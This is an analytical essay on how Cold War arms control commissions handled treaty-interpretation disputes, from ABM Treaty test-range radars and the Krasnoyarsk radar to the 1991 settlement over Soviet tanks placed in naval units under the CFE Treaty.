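One loophole remained. In 1978 the parties had promised not to test air defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time, but they had also agreed that air defence radars could keep protecting the range, whatever else was happening there. A party could therefore switch on an air defence radar during an ABM test and say the radar was only guarding the range.

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding*, signed on 6 June 1985, largely removed this excuse. Each side agreed not to launch an ABM interceptor from a test range, or a strategic missile towards it, while air defence equipment there was *operating*. The earlier promise had covered only *testing*, so the change meant that observers no longer had to work out why the radar was on.

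A flat ban would have been unsafe because an unknown aircraft might approach during a test. The parties made an exception for hostile or unidentified aircraft and required the side that used it to report the circumstances within thirty days. The other side might be unable to check the stated reason, but each use created a record, and a government that reported an unidentified aircraft during every test would soon have had to explain the pattern.

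Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that during Ronald Reagan's first term, the commission's role shrank and public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The two sides still agreed on this narrow technical point in 1985, which suggests that a definition is easier to extend than to create. They had already agreed on the rule's purpose and needed only to close a gap in it.

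### Silos, shelters and the SS-19

The commission's other disputes of the 1970s involved different kinds of uncertainty. The dispute over the unfamiliar Soviet silos of 1973 was about facts, so the commission didn't need to define any terms. The United States closed the discussion once intelligence supported the Soviet explanation, but kept the right to reopen it.

Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that the process had taken seven years, counting from the first construction in 1970, and that Washington had then simply accepted the Soviet explanation. Everard replies that the United States asked about the silos within about six months of noticing additional ones in early 1973, and that such intelligence takes time to analyse. He is also right that accepting the explanation was not a failure if it was true. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about secrecy, since the public could not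 judge the evidence.

More intelligence could not have settled the argument over the American shelters on Minuteman silos, because the doubt was about wording. Besides "deliberate," the word "current" was open to argument. The ban on concealment exempted "current" construction practices, and American crews had used shelters since 1962, but the 1973 shelters were much larger. Graybeal considered the complaint about them the only real and legitimate one from the Soviet side. He thought that Soviet officials raised some others, such as a query about 177 disused Atlas and Titan launchers, partly to balance the American complaints. Buchheim estimated that the commission split its time on compliance almost equally between the two sides' complaints, and said that the Soviet side insisted on this.

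The dispute continued after the two governments confirmed a common view in 1977, but the complaint changed. In November 1978 Soviet negotiators argued that the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the parties included in SALT II a ban on shelters that impeded verification.

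A Soviet case ended in a similar way. In early 1977 the United States objected to a large net over a test silo. The Soviets said the Interim Agreement did not apply to the net, but then took it down. In both cases a government changed what it was doing without accepting the other's interpretation. This can be good for security, but it offers little guidance for the next dispute.

The SS-19 was the commission's clearest failure to settle a term, though most of the failure happened during the treaty negotiations, before the commission existed. A Soviet adviser had told an American counterpart then that a missile between the existing light and heavy types was coming. The Americans tried to get a limit on missile volume, failed, and got a limit on enlarging silos instead. That limit stopped the Soviet Union from putting its largest missile, the SS-9, into a silo for the much smaller SS-11, but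 it did not stop the SS-19. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "no one should have dreamed" that it would.

After the United States raised the SS-19 in the commission, the discussion soon moved to the SALT II talks, where the two sides were already negotiating the line between light and heavy missiles. Graybeal thought this sensible, because negotiating one issue in two places meant that "you are likely to buy the same horse twice". A commission can do little to clarify a term that the parties deliberately left undefined because they disagreed about it. Moscow had refused to limit missiles of this size, and any interpretation that covered the SS-19 would have given Washington a limit it had failed to obtain in the original negotiations.

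Some senators had nevertheless taken the one-sided American definition of "heavy" as binding. Graybeal recalled that as commissioner he faced the argument that even if the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". He answered that such presentations can explain a treaty's language but cannot change its meaning. Senator John Glenn feared that the same thing was happening again with SALT II, which made the SS-19 the upper limit for new light missiles. American officials gave figures of 90,000 kilograms for launch-weight and 3,600 for throw-weight, and the Soviet side said nothing about them. A CIA official explained that the United States was using the figures for its own new missile and had not said that they described the Soviet one.

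Graybeal warned the senators that silence did not mean agreement, because a government that says nothing keeps its options open. Both he and Buchheim still saw some value in unilateral statements. A government can usefully announce what it intends to do itself, which gives the other side a chance to object before the treaty is ratified. Announcing what the other side may do is much less effective.

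### How specific should a definition be?

Drawing on his experience, Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential to an agreement's survival, but he also thought a definition could be too specific. If the negotiators had put numerical limits on "tested in an ABM mode" in 1972, they might have invited the other side to design around them. General language left a government freer to challenge any activity that worried it.

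He applied the same reasoning to the ban on deliberate concealment, especially where it affected telemetry, the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Specifying exactly which data each side needed to check compliance would have revealed something about what American intelligence services could collect. He believed a broader phrase protected those secrets and put the United States in a better position to complain later.

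The 1978 definition fits this advice better than one might expect. It lists events, such as a radar guiding an interceptor, and sets no altitude or speed below which a test is safe. The American reading of 1972 had referred to altitude, but the final text dropped it. An engineer can reduce a radar's power by three per cent to get under a ceiling, but no such small adjustment changes whether the radar guided an interceptor. Engineers can still design around a list of events. An interceptor that needs no ABM radar for guidance would avoid much of the list, which is presumably why the parties reserved that case.

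Graybeal preferred general language but did not dwell on its drawback, which is that it gives the other side the same freedom to complain. The phrase "deliberate concealment" let the United States question Soviet nets, but it also let the Soviet Union pursue the Minuteman shelters until the Americans gave them up. The loose American exemption for range instruments also helped the Soviet Union defend the SA-5. General wording favours whichever government is making the accusation, and both governments regularly made accusations and faced them.

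### Candour and public suspicion

The argument for privacy is that officials are more candid behind closed doors. The Soviet Union volunteered that it was late in dismantling its 41 launchers, and American intelligence officials thought the top leadership must have approved the admission. Buchheim said that his Soviet counterparts would tolerate the word "cheating" inside the commission but resented hearing it in public. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet specialist whom Everard quotes, argued that misunderstandings are unavoidable in such technical treaties, and that publicity turns these misunderstandings into political conflicts.

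The commission's private business still attracted publicity. Before the special session on compliance in early 1975, American publications reported that the commission would discuss Soviet "violations", and Moscow protested. It protested again in March 1978, after the United States had published a paper on compliance. The regulations barred publishing proceedings without both commissioners' consent, but Graybeal said it had been made clear during their negotiation that neither commissioner could veto his government's decision to publish.

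Silence also made accusations hard to answer. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had repeatedly and flagrantly violated its treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had exaggerated, but he told the senators so in a secret hearing. Muskie pointed out that when a specific charge gets no specific answer, the public is more likely to believe it than a general assurance that all is well.

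The commission published some of its results, including a communiqué on its review of the treaty (Standing Consultative Commission, 1977). But an official history that the US government gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 referred only to "useful discussions" in 1977 and 1978 about certain provisions. The State Department's public report of July 1979 disclosed that the parties had clarified the rules on test ranges. Its account of the SA-5 ended by saying that the radar activity had stopped and that monitoring would continue. It did not mention that the two governments had agreed on a definition eight months earlier.

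Outsiders therefore could not check later accusations against the agreed meaning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a charge by Mr. Beard, a member of Congress, that the Soviet Union had twice tested the radar of a newer air defence system, the SA-10, in an ABM mode. To judge that claim, a reader would have needed to know whether the radar had guided an interceptor or only tracked a missile, but the document that made this distinction decisive was still secret.

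## What went wrong in the later ABM Treaty disputes?

Between 1983 and 2002 Washington and Moscow argued over three larger questions, and the Standing Consultative Commission settled none of them permanently. The Soviet Union built a radar where the treaty did not allow one, and denied the violation for six years. The Reagan administration announced on its own that a central ban covered less than many senators had understood. The commission then spent almost four years working out which defences were permitted and which were forbidden, but the resulting texts never took effect. One explanation is that the commission was too weak, since it could not inspect anything or issue rulings. The other is that one of the governments no longer wanted the limit, in which case a stronger commission would have made little difference.

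### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A country that wants to shoot down missiles over its whole territory needs large radars to track them, and these take years to build. If neither side had such radars in its interior, each would have years of notice before the other could complete a nationwide defence. Article VI(b) therefore allows new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of a country's territory and "oriented outward". Agreed Statement F, which accompanied the treaty, allows phased-array radars above the three-million ceiling only at permitted ABM sites or test ranges, on the periphery for early warning, for tracking objects in outer space, or as national technical means.

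In July 1983 American intelligence detected a very large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions President Reagan approved for a 1988 review of the treaty, places the radar over 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The radar pointed north-east across Soviet territory, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away.

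The first exchange about the radar in the commission became public through a leak. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) drew on a secret American report. It described how the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for construction to stop until the two sides had resolved the matter. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said the radar would track manned Soviet spacecraft and help check that both countries were keeping their obligations in outer space. These purposes matched two of the exemptions in Agreed Statement F, so the radar was lawful where it stood if his account was true.

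The Americans had to infer the radar's purpose from its design. Ellis replied that it could not observe current Soviet manned spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and that it resembled radars that Soviet officials had themselves described as early-warning systems. It also filled an obvious gap in Soviet warning coverage. According to the 1988 instructions in the State Department directive, the antenna's angle was better suited to watching the horizon, where attacking missiles would first appear, than to watching space. The instructions acknowledged that the radar might occasionally track a satellite in a medium or high orbit, but said other Soviet radars did this better. The International Court of Justice later used much the same reasoning in a case about Japanese whaling, comparing a programme's design with its stated aim.

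American officials made a weaker case about the radar's purpose. The secret report argued that a lawful site on the north-eastern border would have given the Soviet Union six more minutes of warning, so early warning could not be the reason for building inland. It concluded that the likely motive was a nationwide defence. A CIA report of June 1986, most of which stayed secret until 2000, gave a different explanation. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the agency concluded the radar was for early warning, and that its builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. Even if the CIA was right, the radar broke Article VI(b), because the article restricts where an early-warning radar may stand and which way it may face.

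Some Soviet officials knew this. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the note in translation. By then Katayev and the Americans read the article the same way, but the Soviet government kept claiming in public that the radar was for space tracking.

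The Soviet Union was also looking for a trade. In November 1987, six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum, National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested mothballing the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States did the same with its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years. They proposed leaving the other American accusations to the commission, which suggests that it now had a lesser role.

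Thule and Fylingdales did raise a real question of interpretation. Both early-warning sites predated the treaty, and the United States was replacing their equipment with large phased-array radars. Soviet officials argued that these were new radars outside American territory, which Article VI forbids. American officials answered that Article VI(b) restricts only what a party deploys "in the future", and that it exempted the existing sites and any equipment later installed there. They also said that Soviet delegates had claimed the same right to modernise. The text doesn't settle whether "deploy" includes replacing, and the commission could have settled it with an agreed statement like the one from 1978. But Moscow wanted to use the question as a bargaining chip, and Washington refused to link it to Krasnoyarsk.

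By 1988 the American government had little interest in discussing definitions. It told its delegates to keep the treaty review to a week, avoid discussing the "precise legal meanings" of the articles, and say that a second commission session that year was unnecessary. During the review the senior Soviet official, Viktor Karpov, conceded privately that the radar was in the wrong place. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, he suggested fitting baffles to restrict its beam, or running it jointly with the Americans to track objects in deep space. He also asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. The Americans insisted on demolition because only that would restore the years of notice the siting rule was meant to give. The review ended without a joint statement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty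 Review* (1988) recorded more than five years of fruitless complaints and ruled out a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood.

In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that building it was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum two years earlier. In May 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported that dismantling had begun and linked it to Soviet hopes for a strategic arms treaty.

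Of the three disputes, this one best supports the view that the commission was too weak. The Soviet Union wanted a cheap radar, but it also wanted the treaty, since it was asking for a ten-year promise to keep it. Inspectors, or a panel able to rule on the evidence, might have refuted the space-tracking claim in 1983 or 1984 and made denial harder. But the commission's weakness was partly a matter of choice. In March 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported considerable support within the Reagan administration for abolishing the commission, and Everard argues that the administration failed to use it to resolve complaints.

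A dispute over radars at Gomel, in Belarus, suggests that a clear definition could make a violation easier to show but could not guarantee a remedy. The United States held that the radars were of a type "tested in an ABM mode". The 1978 text banned deploying such radars outside ABM sites and test ranges, whatever their function, so the Americans did not have to prove what the radars were for. But the 1988 review ended without a Soviet promise to remove them.

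### The broad and narrow readings

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that might include lasers in orbit. Article V of the ABM Treaty was an obstacle because it commits each party not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading, under which the ban on development and testing did not cover systems based on "other physical principles" than those of the interceptors and radars of 1972. People called this the broad reading because it permitted more. Under the older, narrow reading, Article V covered every technology. The administration maintained that the broad reading was correct but said its programme would keep to the narrow one for the time being.

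Six months earlier, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had made the textual case for the broad reading in *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). It argued that if Article II's list of interceptors, launchers and radars defines "ABM systems", then Article V's ban covers only systems built from those three things, and a laser in orbit falls outside it. Newer devices would instead come under Agreed Statement D, which leaves limits on systems that "are created in the future" to discussion in the commission and agreement by amendment. The foundation added that creating something ordinarily includes developing and testing it, and that the drafters left the phrase "develop, test, or deploy" out of Agreed Statement D. It also argued that if Article V already banned these devices, there would have been no need to discuss limiting them.

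Supporters of the narrow reading point to the words just before that list, which define an ABM system by its purpose, so a laser built to counter strategic missiles plainly qualifies. They read the components of 1972 as examples, since "currently consisting of" would be an odd way to introduce a closed list. On this view Agreed Statement D is still needed, because Article V does not restrict systems at fixed sites on land. Without the statement, a party might have claimed a right to put a fixed laser at its permitted ABM site. The statement requires the two governments to agree first.

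The disagreement was therefore narrower than it sounded. Both readings allowed a party to test a fixed, land-based laser at an ABM range, and in the American government's version neither allowed it to deploy one without a further agreement. They differed on field tests of a laser in orbit, which the narrow reading banned and the broad reading allowed up to the point of deployment. The Heritage Foundation went further than the government, arguing that even deployment might require only prior discussion. Under the 1988 instructions, Agreed Statement D prohibits deployment but leaves development and testing free "regardless of basing mode".

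The narrow reading fits the text better. Agreed Statement D refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which makes little sense if an ABM system can consist only of 1972 components. The record of the Senate's 1972 hearings is less clear. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told a senator who asked about lasers that development work on new principles was "not prohibited", though deployment would require an amendment. Supporters of the broad reading often quote this exchange, but the senator had not asked about a laser in space, and Smith's answer is also correct under the narrow reading for a laser on land. Even the Heritage Foundation conceded that a number of remarks by American officials supported the narrow reading.

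The Senate's main objection was constitutional. An American president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators voting have approved it, and they rely on the executive's explanation of what it means. Senator Sam Nunn, who reviewed the negotiating and ratification records in 1987, concluded that the Senate had approved the narrow reading and that a president could not later adopt a different one on his own. If he could, the Senate's approval would guarantee little. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time, unless the Senate approved a change or Congress passed a law.

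The senators were talking about what their own president was free to do. Their argument is compatible with Sidney Graybeal's point about the SS-19, that what officials tell Congress cannot change what a treaty means, because Graybeal was talking about what bound the Soviet Union. Between the two countries, the broad reading failed because Moscow never accepted it, and one party's view is not a subsequent agreement.

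The commission had little chance to agree on a shared reading. Under the 1988 instructions, American delegates were to refer Soviet questions about future American defence plans to a different set of talks, and to ask Washington for guidance if "other physical principles" came up in connection with one American interceptor test. The second explanation is stronger here. The administration wanted to test weapons that the narrow reading prohibited, and it could hardly expect Soviet delegates to agree to a definition that allowed those tests. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

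### Drawing a line for theatre defences

The ABM Treaty left countries free to build defences against shorter-range, or "theatre", missiles, as long as these defences could not counter strategic missiles. It did not say what made a missile strategic. The 1972 agreement on offensive arms used a range of 5,500 kilometres for missiles on land, but it also covered Soviet submarines whose missiles flew only 1,400 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that this had become a problem by the 1990s, when China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If a range of 1,400 kilometres made a missile strategic, any defence tested against a missile like the CSS-2 would count as an ABM system.

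Iraq's missile attacks during the 1991 Gulf War increased American interest in theatre missile defences. In November 1993 the United States opened talks in the commission on how to distinguish these defences from ABM systems. It proposed to count an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had *demonstrated* that it could destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia feared that American theatre defences could stop its missiles even if they had never been tested against such fast targets, and asked for much tighter limits.

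| | First US proposal | Russian counter-proposal | 1997 text, slower interceptors | 1997 text, faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum target range in tests | None | 3,500 km | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptor speed | No limit | 3 km/s | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s, with no ceiling |
| Does the system comply? | Yes, unless tests demonstrate ABM capability | No, if it is capable, even without such tests | Yes, if tests respect the target limits | Each government decides for its own systems |
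| Numbers and locations | No limit | Limits linked to the missile threat | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, only general principles |

The two governments agreed on rules for slower interceptors first because these rules barely restricted American plans. THAAD, the army's most advanced system, had an interceptor speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second, just under the ceiling Russia proposed. But the navy was considering two options with interceptor speeds of between 4 and 4.8 kilometres per second, and the ceiling would have ruled out both. In 1994 American negotiators offered to accept a limit of 3 kilometres per second for land-based systems if the United States could test faster naval interceptors up to six times a year. The talks stalled, and after Republicans won control of Congress, the administration went back to proposing a limit only on the speed of targets.

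Limits on target speed also did least to reassure Russia when the interceptors were faster. Ignoring the time needed to accelerate, an interceptor at 4.5 kilometres per second travels 50% farther than one at 3 kilometres per second in the same time, so a single ship can defend a larger area. Independent critics pointed out that an interceptor proven against targets flying at 5 kilometres per second would still be of some use against one flying at 7, because its performance would decline gradually. Russia was worried about how the system might perform in a war, and the target limits restricted only what the United States could prove in a test.

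By October 1996 the commission had finished a text on slower interceptors. *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* (Cerniello, 1997) reports that Russia cancelled the signing at the last minute and refused to sign until the two sides had dealt with faster interceptors. The refusal made sense as a bargaining tactic, because the first text protected most of the American programmes and would have left Washington with less reason to negotiate over the rest.

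Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin ended the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. The commission completed the second text on 21 August, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements on 26 September. They accepted the same target limits for faster interceptors and banned those based in space. They did not agree on when a faster system would count as an ABM system, so each government would judge its own using the 1978 definition, which was still secret in 2000. The United States also declared that it had no plans for land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5, but it could change this statement at any time.

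The parties promised to discuss further questions in the commission but soon disagreed about what that promise meant. American officials said it gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought both governments had to agree before the United States could deploy a faster system. The texts were still a real achievement for slower systems, which no longer had to pass the 1978 test if their trials stayed within the target limits, but for faster systems they mostly set out how the parties would discuss their disagreements.

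### Why the 1997 agreements never took effect

The commissioners had put the 1978 definition into effect on the day they signed it. In 1993 the Clinton administration expected to do much the same, since it described the new talks as an effort to "clarify" the treaty. Congress objected, and in 1994 it passed a law requiring the Senate's approval before any agreement that substantively modified the ABM Treaty could bind the United States. The administration conceded in 1996 that the text on slower interceptors was a substantive change, but suggested that Congress had already authorised it, because a defence law contained the same figures of 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres. In March 1997 it dropped this argument and promised to submit the texts as amendments.

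A separate memorandum named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty. The administration insisted that it could approve this document, at least, without the Senate. The Senate forced it to submit the memorandum for approval by attaching a condition to an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe. Since the memorandum and the texts on interceptors were to enter into force together, opposition to either could now block both.

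The senators had a good case for voting on the texts. The ban on space-based theatre interceptors went beyond defining a term, and they had learned from the quarrel over the broad reading not to leave the ABM Treaty's meaning to presidents. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some of those who demanded a vote hoped to use the debate to attack the whole treaty. Thirteen Republican senators had told Clinton in 1995 that a "Cold War-era treaty" should not be the cornerstone of American security policy. Supporters of missile defence also feared that the administration would weaken its own systems to avoid arguments with Russia.

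Clinton decided not to submit the 1997 agreements to the Senate until the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty cutting strategic weapons, which it did only in April 2000. By then, as NTI records, his administration had asked Russia for much larger changes to the ABM Treaty so that it could build a limited national missile defence with a site in Alaska. The administration held the 1997 agreements back during these negotiations and never submitted them.

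The commission was slow and needed two presidents to break its deadlock, but it produced texts that all five governments signed. The agreements failed because too many American politicians no longer wanted the limit that the texts were meant to preserve, so a stronger commission would not have rescued them. George W. Bush openly opposed the limit. On 13 December 2001 he gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

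The old limits still affected American test plans in the treaty's final months. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group warned that some planned tests might violate the treaty, including one that would use ABM and non-ABM radars together. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said the United States would postpone or change such tests if it could not agree with Russia on modifying the treaty. When Bush announced the withdrawal five months later, he said it would free the country to carry out the testing it needed.

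## How was the dispute over Soviet equipment in naval units settled?

In November 1990, as they signed the CFE Treaty, the 22 signatories exchanged detailed data in Vienna on their armed forces. The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in the treaty's area, between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet government said they belonged to organisations that the treaty did not cover. More than half were in naval units on land. The Soviet High Command had recently moved three motorised rifle divisions from the army to the naval infantry (the Soviet marines) and to a new coastal defence force. The divisions kept their tanks, which the Soviet government said no longer counted under the treaty.

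### What the treaty counted, and what the talks left out

Article III of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 1990) requires states to count "all" tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in the area, with seven exceptions. A state need not count equipment that is in manufacture, used only for research, in a historical collection, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, or crossing the area within seven days. The remaining exception is for armoured vehicles and some helicopters in organisations "designed and structured to perform in peacetime internal security functions". None of the exceptions mentions a navy.

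The treaty defines the equipment mostly by measurements. A tracked fighting vehicle, for example, is a battle tank if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres. A tank transferred from the army to the navy still meets both criteria.

The negotiators had agreed at the outset to leave navies out. Their mandate of January 1989 covered conventional forces "based on land" and provided that naval forces "will not be addressed". In December 1989 a British defence minister told Parliament that all the participants had agreed to exclude maritime forces (Hansard, 1989). NATO wanted this exclusion, but Soviet officials argued that naval forces mattered to the military balance in Europe. The mandate did not specify whether "naval forces" meant only ships or everything a navy owned, including a tank battalion in barracks.

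Soviet diplomats relied on this exclusion to argue that equipment assigned to naval units was outside the treaty because the units themselves were. The treaty's preamble refers to the mandate, which gives the argument some support. A separate agreement on land-based naval aircraft gives it a little more. That agreement, published with the *Declaration of the States Parties* (1990), let each group of states keep up to 430 of these aircraft outside the treaty's limits. It would arguably have been unnecessary if Article III already covered everything a navy kept on land.

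The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, rejected the Soviet reading. They could point to the same text on aircraft, which showed that the parties wrote down an exemption for naval equipment when they wanted one. The parties also limited each country to 400 of the exempt aircraft. According to *Inspections and Verification*, part of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty, this limit was meant to stop the Soviet Union from reclassifying air force planes as naval ones. Article XII also requires a state that reassigns tanks or artillery to an organisation outside its conventional armed forces to notify the other parties, but it does not say that the equipment then stops counting towards the treaty's limits.

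The Western reading is stronger. The mandate set the scope of the negotiations, while Article III records what the parties agreed. In that article, "all" is followed by seven specific exceptions, which makes an unstated eighth unlikely. The Soviet reading would also have let any party keep as many tanks as it wanted by transferring them to its navy on paper.

American officials disagreed about why Moscow had put the equipment in naval units. Some at the Pentagon called it "plain old chiseling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*. A State Department expert thought the Soviet General Staff wanted to remind NATO of its insistence on excluding navies, and to have navies covered in the next round of talks. He added that Soviet generals now had to defend the country without the buffer of the Warsaw Pact, and wanted to keep as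 many weapons in Europe as they could.

### From the data exchange to deadlock

The Joint Consultative Group began meeting within days of signature, under the treaty's provisional application, and met almost continuously that winter. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada used the meetings to question the Soviet data. Part of the dispute was factual. American officials initially believed that the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items too low. Soviet officials answered that they had moved, exported or destroyed the missing equipment before signature, and in January 1991 new American intelligence estimates reduced the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. That largely ended the argument over facts and left the question of whether naval tanks counted.

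The treaty gave each state 90 days to correct its data. In February the Soviet Union agreed to count the equipment of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security organisations. It still refused to count 5,457 items: 3,738 in naval units, 1,701 armoured personnel carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operate land-based nuclear missiles) and 18 armoured vehicles in civil defence units. The Joint Consultative Group decides by consensus, so the 21 other members could not adopt their own reading if the Soviet Union objected.

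But they could hold up the whole treaty by refusing to ratify it. On 14 February Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate, and *Inspections and Verification* records that the dispute delayed ratification in all signatory countries. The United States also warned that NATO might not continue the follow-on talks about troop numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials thought Moscow needed a troop agreement more than NATO did, because the Soviet Union had already promised to withdraw almost all its forces from Eastern Europe.

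Moscow first offered not to repeat the manoeuvre if the three divisions could stay classified as naval infantry. In March it offered to count half of the roughly 5,000 disputed items, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*. NATO governments rejected both offers. They wanted the Soviet Union to renounce its attempt to reinterpret the treaty after signing it, and no reading of Article III could justify counting only half of the equipment. Still, the second offer showed that Moscow was willing to bargain. By then the dispute had become the main obstacle to completing START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms, and to setting a date for the next summit.

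The West also had something to lose by withholding ratification. The treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate about 23,500 items of equipment. NATO had to eliminate about 12,000, of which some 10,000 were former East German weapons that Germany had inherited. Some observers also suspected that the Soviet High Command wanted the treaty to fail and would have welcomed delay, but Gorbachev wanted both treaties and the summit.

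### The bargain of May and June 1991

In May, Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, to Washington. *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, a 1995 article by Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, reports that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev not to come home without a solution. Moiseyev brought new proposals that contained most of the eventual deal. After two days of talks, he met for about fifteen minutes with Bush, who repeated the Western position, according to the 1991 *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting*.

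Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, reached agreement in Lisbon on 1 June. Bush told reporters that day that other countries still had to acquiesce but would do so "because it is fair", and that they had been "very anxious" for the United States to take the lead (*Exchange With Reporters on Soviet-United States Relations*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1991). But Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that Washington and Moscow were settling questions about a multilateral treaty between themselves. The two governments had kept their allies informed only some of the time, although these four countries had a more direct interest than the United States in the number of Soviet tanks in Europe.

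On 14 June, before the treaty was in force, an extraordinary conference of the 22 signatories met in Vienna. The Soviet government presented a statement of its obligations, and the other 21 governments accepted it in identical statements. One later history places the conference in The Hague on 18 June, but the statements and Hansard (1991) both give Vienna and 14 June. The bargain had been negotiated bilaterally, and the conference only gave it legal form.

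### What each side gave up

The Soviet Union could leave the disputed equipment in its naval units but had to make equal cuts elsewhere. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the figures.

| Equipment | Coastal defence | Naval infantry | Total | Matching cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 813 | 120 | 933 | Destroy or convert 933 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 972 | 753 | 1,725 | Destroy or convert 972; modify 753 so that they no longer count |
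| Artillery pieces | 846 | 234 | 1,080 | Destroy 1,080 |

The naval totals were ceilings, so the navy could reduce its holdings but not increase them. Forty months after the treaty entered into force, naval equipment would also have to fit within the overall Soviet limits. The limit for tanks was 13,150, so if naval units kept all 933 of theirs, the other Soviet forces in the area could have 12,217. Each tank the navy gave up would allow the other forces one more, leaving the Soviet total unchanged. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the Soviet Union would "in practice comply" with the treaty's limits, which does not establish whether it had accepted the Western reading.

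Half of the destruction or conversion had to take place inside the treaty's area. For the other half, the Soviet Union could move equipment east of the Urals and destroy or convert an equal number of items there. It had to leave enough visible evidence for other states to check the results by satellite, but they had no right to inspect them on the ground. While the delegations were checking the text, American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators replied that destroying half a tank would be "absurd" and agreed to 467 inside the area, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the American government's explanation of the documents.

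The 753 vehicles due for modification were MT-LBs, a type of armoured personnel carrier. Workers would replace the seats on one side with welded ammunition racks, so that the vehicle carried fewer troops. The treaty classed the result as a "look-alike", which did not count towards the limits. This also reduced the count by reclassifying equipment, but all the parties had agreed to it in advance, and an inspector could check it by looking inside the vehicle.

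The West made concessions on inspection. The treaty allowed inspectors to visit declared military sites up to an annual quota, and the host could not refuse. The naval units would instead be open only to challenge inspections, which a host could refuse if it gave a reasonable assurance that no equipment limited by the treaty was present. This was less of a concession than it seems, because the negotiators had agreed before signature to exempt naval infantry from declared-site inspections. Soviet negotiators conceded that systematic refusals would breach their promise of effective verification.

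The United States also made a concession on the Strategic Rocket Forces. These forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers, which would not count towards the Soviet total, but could have no other treaty-limited equipment (the five categories that the treaty caps). The statement based this on the exception for internal security, which was a more plausible argument for the rocket forces than for naval infantry because the rocket forces had to guard nuclear weapons. American officials also had reason to want those weapons well guarded if the Soviet Union became less stable.

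### Why the pledge was "outside the framework"

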